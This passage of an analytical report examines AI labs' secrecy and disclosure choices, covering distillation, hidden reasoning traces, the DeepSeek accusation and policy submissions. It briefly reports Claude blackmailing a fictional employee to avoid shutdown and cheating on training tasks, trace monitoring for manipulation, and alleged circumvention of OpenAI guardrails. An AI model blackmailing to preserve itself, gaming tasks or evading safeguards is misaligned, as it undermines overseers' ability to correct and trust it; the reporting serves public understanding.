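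Hassabis and Manyika presented this rivalry as background to a revision of Google's AI principles, which set out what kinds of work the company will do. They did not use it to justify withholding anything. In another part of the essay, on Google's safety framework, they announced recommendations on which models need the strongest protection against theft of their weights, but did not say who might steal them. They also pointed to more than 300 papers that Google's teams had published on responsibility and safety.

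This statement is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, and it is easy to read too much into it. By 2025, essays on AI policy often began with a sentence about democracies leading in AI, and a company could include one without changing anything it did. Google had been holding back papers since early 2023 because of OpenAI, and the essay contains no new reason for doing so.

In an interview that Axios (2025) published ten days after the essay came out, Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He added that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was becoming more difficult. He apparently wanted democracies to be ahead and the race to ease, and it is hard to have both unless the other side agrees to slow down.

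### Guarding methods and disclosing risks

On June 5, 2025, three months after warning about stolen secrets, Amodei published an essay in The New York Times arguing that AI companies should be required to be more open. Congress was considering a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei thought ten years was far too long for a technology that could change the world within two, writing that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill’s decade-long state regulatory freeze*.

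Amodei later summarised this position in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and model tests, and report serious safety incidents. Nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Disclosure would give the public and scientists evidence for better laws later.

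The two demands are compatible because they concern different information. Anthropic has reported that in a laboratory test Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who was about to shut it down. This is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the model, and it doesn't help a Chinese lab train a better one. Amodei had less to lose from a disclosure law than some competitors did, since Anthropic already published much of what the law would require.

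But a lab sometimes can't describe a risk without revealing a method. Amodei gave an example in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Anthropic had trained Claude on tasks that it could pass by cheating, while instructing it not to cheat. Claude cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other situations. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude instead that cheating was welcome during training, since it would help the researchers understand the tasks. To explain this danger, Amodei had to reveal part of how Anthropic trains its models. He also revealed the fix, which is only a few words long and which any lab in the world can now use. He evidently thought this was good, because he argued in the same essay that companies should share such problems so that others can watch for them.

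His 2026 essays largely keep the division but make both sides stricter. In January he still thought transparency laws were the right place to start. By June he had decided they were not enough, largely because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had proved so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. He now wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government to be able to block any model that failed. The same proposal would require developers to protect their weights and work with the government against major attackers. It would also have democracies share chips and deny them to adversaries.

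In July 2026 he said he also wanted the government to control distillation, because he thought it was helping Chinese companies build powerful open-weight models. But he did not call for a blanket ban on such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Zuckerberg in effect replied the next day, arguing that giving everyone very capable AI would protect people from a future in which a few companies and governments controlled it.

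## Hidden reasoning traces and the accusation against DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025

The reports on which Amodei took no position in January 2025 came mainly from OpenAI, which suspected DeepSeek of training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, and hidden the model's reasoning traces from users. If a Chinese company can train its models on an American model's output, a lab that wants to keep its abilities from China has a reason to show less of that output.

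### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large, expensive model had learned to a small one that was cheap to run. All three worked at Google, and in 2023 Jeff Dean told the company's researchers to hold back their papers.

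A neural network of this kind gives each possible output i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, which makes the differences between unlikely outputs easier to learn. The developer then adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

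where p_i is the probability the teacher gives to output i and q_i is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are useful too. A good image model almost never mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from a student's training examples. After they corrected the student's bias against guessing 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

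A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time. Suppose a teacher model continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90%, Sydney at 9% and Toronto at 1%. One student model gives these cities 70%, 25% and 5%, and another gives them 70%, 5% and 25%. Measured against the teacher's probabilities with natural logarithms, the loss is 0.48 for the first student and 0.60 for the second, so training can correct the mistake of rating Toronto likelier than Sydney.

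A company that copies a rival's model through an API usually receives only text. Kim and Rush described how to distil from text alone in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a paper on machine translation. The teacher writes an output for each input, and the developer trains the student on those outputs as if people had written them. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) gives the loss for this case, which in the notation used above is

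L ≈ −log q(t | s)

where s is the input and t is the text the teacher wrote. In the Australian example the copier sees only "Canberra", both students have a loss of 0.36, and nothing tells them apart. The copier could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, but that takes many more queries.

### Why traces are worth more than answers

When a model is distilled from another model's text alone, longer outputs give it more to learn from. The answer to a competition maths problem may be a single number, but the maths examples DeepSeek used to train R1, which included the reasoning, averaged about 6,100 tokens.

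*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares three small models trained on a teacher model's full traces with the same models trained only on its final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the best student solved 74.9% after training on traces and 6.1% after training on answers. The other two solved 57.7% and 30.1% with traces, but 5.2% and 4.2% with answers. On the harder MATH test, the best student scored 44.2% with traces and 10.4% with answers, while the weakest scored under 10% either way.

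This comparison probably exaggerates how much a lab gains by hiding traces. Student models trained only on final answers are likely to learn to answer without reasoning first, which itself puts them at a disadvantage. Commercial models also usually explain their answers, so a copier who cannot see the trace still has an explanation to train on.

The gap was smaller for models that carry out tasks on websites. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained on full traces completed 41.5% of its test tasks, and one trained without them completed 33.6%. Students did worst when the researchers cut each block of reasoning short, completing 31.0% with 500 characters per block and 26.8% with 250, perhaps because they had learned to break off mid-thought. A lab that wants to hinder copying might therefore do better to show fragments of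 reasoning than to show none, though fragments would also be of little use to honest readers.

DeepSeek showed what traces can do on a large scale by distilling its own model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its researchers collected about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples, limited to responses that reached the right answer, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. The researchers trained six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt on two maths tests (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), a test of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench). The number in a distilled model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

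| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
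| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at maths but did much worse than both in science and programming. Students seem to learn a way of working through maths problems from traces more readily than they learn knowledge. DeepSeek also compared two 32-billion-parameter models. The one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored about 26 points less on AIME than the one trained only to imitate R1. DeepSeek did not train a student on answers alone, so its results show that distillation works well but not how much the traces contribute.

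Copying on this scale would also be cheap, so a lab that shows its traces cannot rely on its prices to keep rivals from collecting them. The 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $260,000 at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1-preview's output.

### OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering, in which it tried different approaches and corrected its mistakes. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes full traces for a handful of difficult problems, but OpenAI decided not to show users the traces for their own questions.

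OpenAI wrote that it had weighed several factors, "including user experience, competitive advantage" and the chance to monitor the model through its traces. It explained only the last. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs of trouble, such as a model planning to manipulate a user. It would not train the traces to follow its policies, because a model trained that way might stop writing down what OpenAI wanted to catch. Without that training, the traces could contain objectionable text, which OpenAI did not want users to see.

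This argument explains why OpenAI left the traces untrained better than it explains why OpenAI hid them. A lab can monitor traces that its users can also read. It has to hide them only if it is unwilling to show unpolished text, and it could instead show the text with a warning. But a company that shows text to millions of customers will be tempted to tidy it up, so the worry was reasonable.

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "competitive advantage", its commercial rationale. The software developer Simon Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on the reasoning it had paid to develop (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Monitoring is a safety reason but not a misuse rationale in the usual sense, because the danger comes from the model rather than its users.

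OpenAI did not mention China or any other state in the announcement. Its use of the word "including" allows for reasons it did not list. But only two months earlier, Altman had written in The Washington Post about keeping sensitive AI material away from authoritarian governments, so the company could have made that argument here.

OpenAI admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and it gave ChatGPT users a summary written by a model. Developers who used the API did not get the summary but still paid for the hidden tokens. OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 of these tokens per request, which could cost up to $1.50. Willison wrote that transparency was everything to him as a developer and called the change "a big step backwards". Without the trace, developers have a harder time telling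 whether a wrong answer from o1 came from unclear instructions or a mistake by the model.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, which the newsletter Asimov's Addendum published after the release of o3, o1's successor, argued for giving outside auditors and safety researchers access to reasoning traces. OpenAI thought traces might reveal misbehaviour before it did harm. Outsiders need many full traces to test that idea, and nobody outside the company could check whether its summaries were faithful to the originals. The post proposed full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and records that regulators could audit, rather than 	full disclosure to the public.

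The post also conceded that the evidence was mixed on whether a trace reflects how a model reaches its answer. If it often doesn't, users who read the trace may trust the answer more than they should. This gives labs a reason to be careful about how they present traces to the public, but it also makes research access more valuable, because researchers could find out how faithful the traces are.

### R1's visible traces and OpenAI's accusation

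DeepSeek, by contrast, released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and R1 in January 2025, with open weights and traces that any user could read. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1's licence let people train new models on the model's outputs. OpenAI's terms of service prohibited this practice, known as distillation.

R1 also shows that OpenAI had some basis for worrying about displaying traces. DeepSeek's researchers rewrote thousands of early traces in a conversational first-person style, for what they said were mainly product reasons, and trained R1 on the results. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. For general questions, they also judged both the trace and the answer for harmful content. Users liked the traces, but DeepSeek had partly chosen their style, and traces trained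 this way may be less reliable for monitoring.

On Monday, January 27, American technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in value. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* quotes him as saying that a student model can send millions of questions to its parent model and "mimic the reasoning process" of the parent.

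OpenAI was more careful than Sacks. ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence of distillation. In a statement printed in full in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share more as it learned more. But it declined to describe its evidence to Nolan for *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025), and Data Center Dynamics noted that it had given no proof.

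The most specific report, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), relied on anonymous sources. According to the report, Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI. Bloomberg did not report what the data contained or which model it came from.

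OpenAI's statement to Nolan comes close to giving a national-security reason for withholding capabilities. The company said it protected its intellectual property partly through "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models". In the same sentence it called for work with the US government against "efforts by adversaries and competitors to take U.S. technology". OpenAI was now saying that it kept some capabilities out of its products partly to protect against Chinese copying, among other things. But it still referred to intellectual property, and it mentioned adversaries and competitors together. DeepSeek was clearly a competitor. OpenAI did not explain in this statement why it was also an adversary, though in March it told the US government that DeepSeek was state-controlled.

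The accusation became more official in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP announced a bipartisan report that described DeepSeek as a serious threat to national security (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, and wrote that leading American AI companies had told it they had "high confidence" in this. CyberScoop quotes a letter in which an unnamed OpenAI executive, describing the results of an internal review, wrote that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs".

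### "The data OpenAI stole from us"

Many people were unsympathetic to OpenAI. 404 Media's article replied with a line of typed laughter and pointed out that OpenAI had built its models from data taken from all over the internet, largely without permission. CyberScoop also found the claim ironic, since American AI companies were fighting numerous lawsuits over their own training data. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, was gentler. He said in *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models* (Chadwick, 2025) that it was unclear whether anyone in the industry was completely "clean".

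OpenAI argues that copyright law allows it to train on public web pages, whereas DeepSeek, if the accusation is true, broke a contract it had accepted to use the API. But a writer whose book went into GPT-4 may not find that distinction very important. The criticism weakens OpenAI's standing to complain, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI described.

Secrecy also makes both complaints harder to judge. In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist refused to say whether GPT-4's training data included pirated material. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check it for text generated by OpenAI's models.

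### Did DeepSeek use OpenAI's outputs?

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they trained V3-Base, the model under R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly. They said they had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of this training. Any company that trained on the web after ChatGPT came out probably has the same problem, and few people would call it distillation.

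DeepSeek answered the accusation of deliberate copying in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as anything one could see in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be 100% sure.

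This denial covers only reasoning examples, so it does not rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs for something else. About 200,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had nothing to do with reasoning, and it reused some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. If Microsoft was right about the accounts it saw, the people behind them may have been collecting ordinary answers for V3.

It seems more likely than not that people connected with DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs on purpose. Microsoft reportedly noticed the traffic months before R1 embarrassed American companies and the stock market fell, so its suspicion was not an excuse invented afterward. But the evidence is still private, and the companies that vouched for it to Congress are DeepSeek's competitors. Cohn told Chadwick that outsiders could not be sure either way without OpenAI's data or knowledge of how DeepSeek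 trained its model.

### How much could it have contributed?

DeepSeek's best defence is R1-Zero, which it trained without example traces. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from V3-Base, gave it problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right in the required format. They did not otherwise constrain its reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

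The method works by comparing a model's attempts at the same question. The model answers each question 16 times, and each attempt i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, so the model learns from its own successful attempts without a teacher. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, ignoring the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

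To build R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand R1-Zero traces that people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on 800,000 more examples (which it also used for distillation), and applied reinforcement learning again. After the first stage, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. So if DeepSeek had included some of o1's traces among its examples, they could have explained very little of R1's ability at maths. They might have contributed more to following instructions and general conversation, where R1 did far better than R1-Zero.

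All of this depends on DeepSeek having done what it described. Tunstall said other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's recipe suggested that it was good enough to work without OpenAI's examples, and that pure reinforcement learning could clearly produce very high performance.

OpenAI's influence may have come earlier, through V3-Base. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, so reinforcement learning works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. In DeepSeek's early trials, two much smaller models did not improve meaningfully on AIME. A base model that had learned from good worked solutions on the web, some of them written by OpenAI's models, would have had a better start.

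DeepSeek tested a version of this worry with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have been trained on o1's output. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, whose questions did not exist when the model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The test shows that a model can learn to reason better without o1's output. It doesn't rule out help from older models such as GPT-4, whose answers had been spreading across the web since 2023, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

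Distillation was therefore probably not the main source of R1's reasoning. How much it contributed to V3 is still unknown. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the Nature referees, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. That is fair about the method, but the referees had no published training data to examine.

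### Could o1's hidden traces have been the source?

DeepSeek could not have obtained o1's raw traces by using the product normally. The API did not return them, and ChatGPT showed only summaries written by another model. DeepSeek also could not have gathered many by accident from the web, because OpenAI had published only a few examples.

That leaves extraction by trickery, which the executive's letter to the House committee seems to describe. But "reasoning outputs" could mean either raw traces that DeepSeek extracted from o1 or the explanations that came with o1's answers. Nolan pointed out that o1's visible answers went step by step and might have been enough to help train a rival model.

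The timing is consistent with either explanation but makes large-scale extraction slightly less plausible. DeepSeek released its preview model about two months after OpenAI released o1's, and in that time its staff would have had to get around OpenAI's guardrails, collect the traces and train on them. R1-Zero's traces are also slight evidence against extraction, because they were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in a single line of thought. One would not expect this from a model that had learned to reason by imitating an English-language product.

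The effect of OpenAI's secrecy depends on how DeepSeek trained R1. If DeepSeek obtained raw traces, OpenAI had failed to hide them and needed stronger guardrails. If it used only the visible answers, hiding the traces had worked as intended but had not stopped a Chinese company from matching o1 on AIME within months. If R1 learned mainly through reinforcement learning, the most useful thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI may have been the news that the approach worked. OpenAI had published that itself, in an announcement with a graph showing that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

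### What the labs showed in 2025

R1 put pressure on American labs to show more of their models' reasoning. On January 31, 2025, a few days after the accusation, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, wrote that the company would soon show much more of it. He was answering questions in the same Reddit session in which Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history. Weil was undecided about showing all of the reasoning, because users wanted it but competitors could use it to distil the models. In February OpenAI began showing longer, more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. It still withheld the raw text, and said that an extra step removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas.

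OpenAI began showing more of its reasoning traces within about ten days of accusing a Chinese company of copying it. Competition explains its policy better than fear of China, which would be expected to make it show less. OpenAI hid its traces when it had the only strong reasoning model on the market, and showed more of them once a free rival showed its own.

Anthropic began with the most open policy of the three American labs. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it let users read the model's raw reasoning, except for passages flagged by its safety systems, in what it called a research preview. It argued that this helped people trust and check answers and helped researchers spot deception. It also warned that the text might not reflect what the model was doing and that people could study it to find ways around the model's safeguards. Asimov's Addendum praised the policy as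 the most transparent and linked it to the company's safety mission and its many business customers.

That openness lasted three months, until Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and started using a smaller model to summarise long traces. Developers who needed the raw text had to ask Anthropic's sales staff for access. The company's documentation gave preventing misuse as a reason for the summaries but did not specify what kind. The term could cover both criminals looking for weaknesses and companies distilling the model.

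In May 2025, Google also hid its models' raw reasoning from developers and gave them summaries instead. It had shown them the raw reasoning of an experimental Gemini model since December 2024. Google presented the change as an improvement, because the summaries sorted a model's thoughts under headings and were easier to read. Some developers complained that they could no longer find out where a prompt had gone wrong, the same objection Willison had made to o1 eight months earlier. The clearer format explains why Google offered summaries but not why it removed the raw text, since it could have offered both.

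By the end of May 2025, OpenAI was showing more of its models' reasoning than it had at o1's launch, Anthropic and Google were showing less than they had in February, and all three had settled on summaries. Their stated reasons were user experience, safety, misuse and competitors, and none of them gave China as a reason in these product announcements. Hiding raw traces has since become more common. *RECAST* (October 2026) describes leading closed models as increasingly giving users a final answer while hiding the reasoning behind it.

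## What the labs told the US government, 2023 to 2025

Policy submissions, the written answers companies give when a US government office asks for public comment, are easier to compare than executives' essays. Several labs answer the same questions within days of each other, while executives choose their own subjects, which makes one year's essays hard to compare with another's. Submissions are also lobbying, written to get something from officials, so they are better evidence of which arguments a company thought would work than of what it believed.

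### Comments on accountability, 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked how AI companies could show outsiders that their systems deserved trust. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) covers both regulation and voluntary measures that produce reliable evidence that a system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. The request was hard for companies to answer without discussing disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic replied in June.

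OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) presents the system card, a document about a product's risks and the company's precautions, as a key part of OpenAI's approach. OpenAI preferred to describe the whole system rather than the model alone, because usage rules and monitoring also affect how much harm a model does. That is true, but the preference also suited a company that had declined three months earlier to describe how it built GPT-4. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models and thought developers might have to tell the government about the training runs that produce them. It called the security of that information crucial but did not say who might steal it, and it did not mention China. The enforcement it described was against its own users, whom it could warn, suspend or ban.

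The NTIA asked whether any accountability measures might do harm. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) warns that audits and disclosures can expose trade secrets, which could "accelerate race dynamics between AI developers or adversarial states". It adds that disclosure could undermine national security by showing malicious actors where a system is vulnerable. Anthropic wanted auditors who could protect a lab's intellectual property, because its theft might threaten national security.

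This is a national-security rationale for secrecy because it links rivalry between states to disclosing less. Anthropic offered it in June 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner's essay and three months after telling the public that it withheld research to avoid speeding up the field. It named no state, though, and it mentioned rival developers alongside rival states. Elsewhere in the comment, it also gave a misuse reason, that malicious actors could misuse stolen weights, and a commercial one, that the weights might represent tens of millions of dollars of computing.

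Anthropic proposed that developers report large training runs only to their own government, through a confidential registry, before starting them. The threshold would be 10^26 arithmetic operations, the figure California later put in its statute. A developer would report the model's size, the computing power, the completion date, the safety plan and the staff responsible. The law would forbid public disclosure and protect the registry against "theft or espionage". Officials would have learned the kind of facts that OpenAI had just refused to publish about GPT-4. The registry would also attract spies, because one who got into it would learn every lab's plans at once.

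Anthropic wanted a similar arrangement for safety tests. Companies would have to disclose their methods and results, but not publicly if this would compromise intellectual property. Outside audits were harder to arrange, because a lab cannot keep its weights secure if other companies regularly handle them. Anthropic was building a tool that would let its auditor, the non-profit Alignment Research Center, train Claude further to look for hidden abilities without direct access to the weights. This is a sensible compromise for some tests, but Anthropic acknowledged that future tests might need the weights themselves, in which case a lab would have to choose between a thorough audit and a secure model.

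### Open weights, 2024

Early in 2024 the NTIA asked for comments on the benefits of open-weight models and on how the risks of publishing weights compared with the risks of keeping them private. A company answering those questions was bound to write about misuse.

In its March 2024 comment, which recounted its history with GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI again argued mainly that a lab hosting its own model can cut off abusers. It added that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards and train it further to make it more dangerous. OpenAI said a lab considering an open release should therefore test what a malicious person could modify the model to do, as well as how it behaves as released.

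But OpenAI's own risk assessments also weakened its case. It rated its models' risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons on a scale from low to critical, and it had concluded that GPT-4 added no significant risk of helping someone create a biological threat. It wrote that the loss of safeguards had "limited consequences" for the time being because even its most capable models were not especially risky. OpenAI still kept GPT-4's weights private. Since its assessment implied that catastrophic misuse would justify withholding only some later model, everyday abuse and money are more likely reasons for its decision on GPT-4.

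OpenAI did not mention China in the comment. It came closest when it predicted that the abilities of frontier models would eventually spread widely, partly because more people were getting access to computing power, "including in countries of concern to the United States". OpenAI wanted society to prepare for this. It suggested giving the operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models to strengthen their defences, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It did not argue here for secrecy on national-security grounds, although this was an obvious place to do so.

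Meta (2024) answered the same request by arguing against secrecy. It wrote that closed models "create an illusion of security" because their weights may leak or be stolen, and then only the developer knows enough to limit the damage. It also argued that limits on open release would make the United States lose its lead and leave a vacuum for "other countries", which it did not name at that point. It noted that the US government had once restricted exports of the encryption in early web browsers and later had to reverse many such rules.

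Meta had itself withheld Audiobox, a model that generates speech, and released only a demonstration and a paper, because people could use the model to impersonate others. It also said that giving away a model might not make business sense when training one could soon cost more than $1 billion. Google (2024) took a milder position in its own comment, describing openness as a spectrum on which a developer weighs benefits against risks for different parts of a system.

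### Counting China and misuse

On March 13, 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). The letter's opening paragraph describes a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "determined to overtake us by 2030" and contrasts American AI with the "autocratic, authoritarian" kind. The comment on open weights a year earlier contains no similar language.

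The table gives hand counts from the running text of both documents, excluding footnotes, addresses and links. The China row counts "China", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP", but not "Chinese" or company names. The misuse row counts only the word "misuse". Rates are per 1,000 words.

| | Comment on open weights, March 2024 | Letter for the AI Action Plan, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | about 2,230 | about 5,540 |
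| China, PRC or CCP | 0 | 34 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 0 | 6.1 |
| "Misuse" | 6 | 0 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 2.7 | 0 |

If the count of misuse also includes "abuse" and "malicious", the 2024 figure doubles to 12, or 5.4 per 1,000 words, and the 2025 figure is still zero.

These numbers exaggerate the change in OpenAI's thinking, because the two offices asked different questions. The 2024 request asked about the dangers of publishing weights. The 2025 request sought the policies needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD, the federal office that handled it, and a company answering that would naturally name America's rivals. Open Legal Blog Archive's *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) notes that the request suggested 20 topics, most of which invite a comparison with China, including chips, energy, intellectual property, national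 security and export controls.

The count also misses ideas that OpenAI expressed in other words. In 2025 the company still mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but called them national security risks, so a reader who searched only for "misuse" would wrongly conclude that it had stopped worrying about them.

The wording of the request only partly explains OpenAI's emphasis on China. OpenAI named China 34 times in fifteen pages, while Anthropic, answering the same request, named it four times in ten pages and Google twice in twelve. Anthropic and Google also both used the word "misuse". OpenAI evidently chose to emphasize China much more than the request required.

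### What OpenAI wanted to protect

Only four of those 34 references concern theft or the control of weights. Seventeen are in the covering letter, ten in the section on export controls, four in the section on copyright, two in the section on infrastructure and one in the section on state laws.

In the section on state laws, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would keep the Commerce Department informed about their models' risks and abilities, and the government would test models on its own secure premises. In return, the companies would get relief from state regulation and would receive classified intelligence about threats from other countries. OpenAI's example of such a threat was "economic espionage by China". The partnership would not change what OpenAI tells the public.

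OpenAI also wanted "strong protections for any company information" that labs shared through the partnership. It didn't say whom the information needed protection from, which could have been spies, competitors, or journalists using public records laws. The arrangement resembles the confidential registry Anthropic had proposed in 2023, except that participation would be voluntary. In both cases, the government would know more about the models, but the public might learn nothing new.

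OpenAI discussed model weights mainly as something to guard in data centres abroad. It sorted countries into three tiers, with China and its allies in the lowest, and wanted friendly countries that hosted American AI to secure the weights, vet the staff and ban Chinese equipment such as Huawei chips. It was unenthusiastic about restricting the weights themselves, writing that "controls on model weights—if any" should balance the protection of American intellectual property against the need to get American models used in place of Chinese ones. In this part of the letter, OpenAI treated competition with China as a reason to release more. It called the choice between open and closed AI a "false choice" and wrote that making open models available in friendly countries would strengthen the American position.

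Some of OpenAI's requests would have created new secrets. It wanted the government to fund custom models trained on classified data and to speed up the security clearances that AI companies need for such work. The public could expect to learn little about those models, but it would not have lost anything it already had, because they would be new government tools.

In its letter, OpenAI described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. It did not repeat its suspicion, raised six weeks earlier, that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, although this was its most obvious argument for secrecy. OpenAI may not have finished its review, or it may have preferred not to discuss copying while asking for the right to train on other people's work.

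### What OpenAI used China for

OpenAI wanted the government to protect its ability to train on copyrighted text without the owners' permission. It argued that Chinese developers would use such text whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* calls it absurd to suggest that the United States would lose the race at once if its companies had to pay for licences.

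OpenAI's premise is reasonable, since a company that can use everything for free has an advantage over one that can't. But having to pay for data is different from having to do without it, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how much data or money was at stake. It asked for wider access to other people's material while keeping its own training data secret, and it didn't offer to tell authors which of their works it had used.

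OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. It argued that state laws would benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted companies in the voluntary partnership to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such rules.

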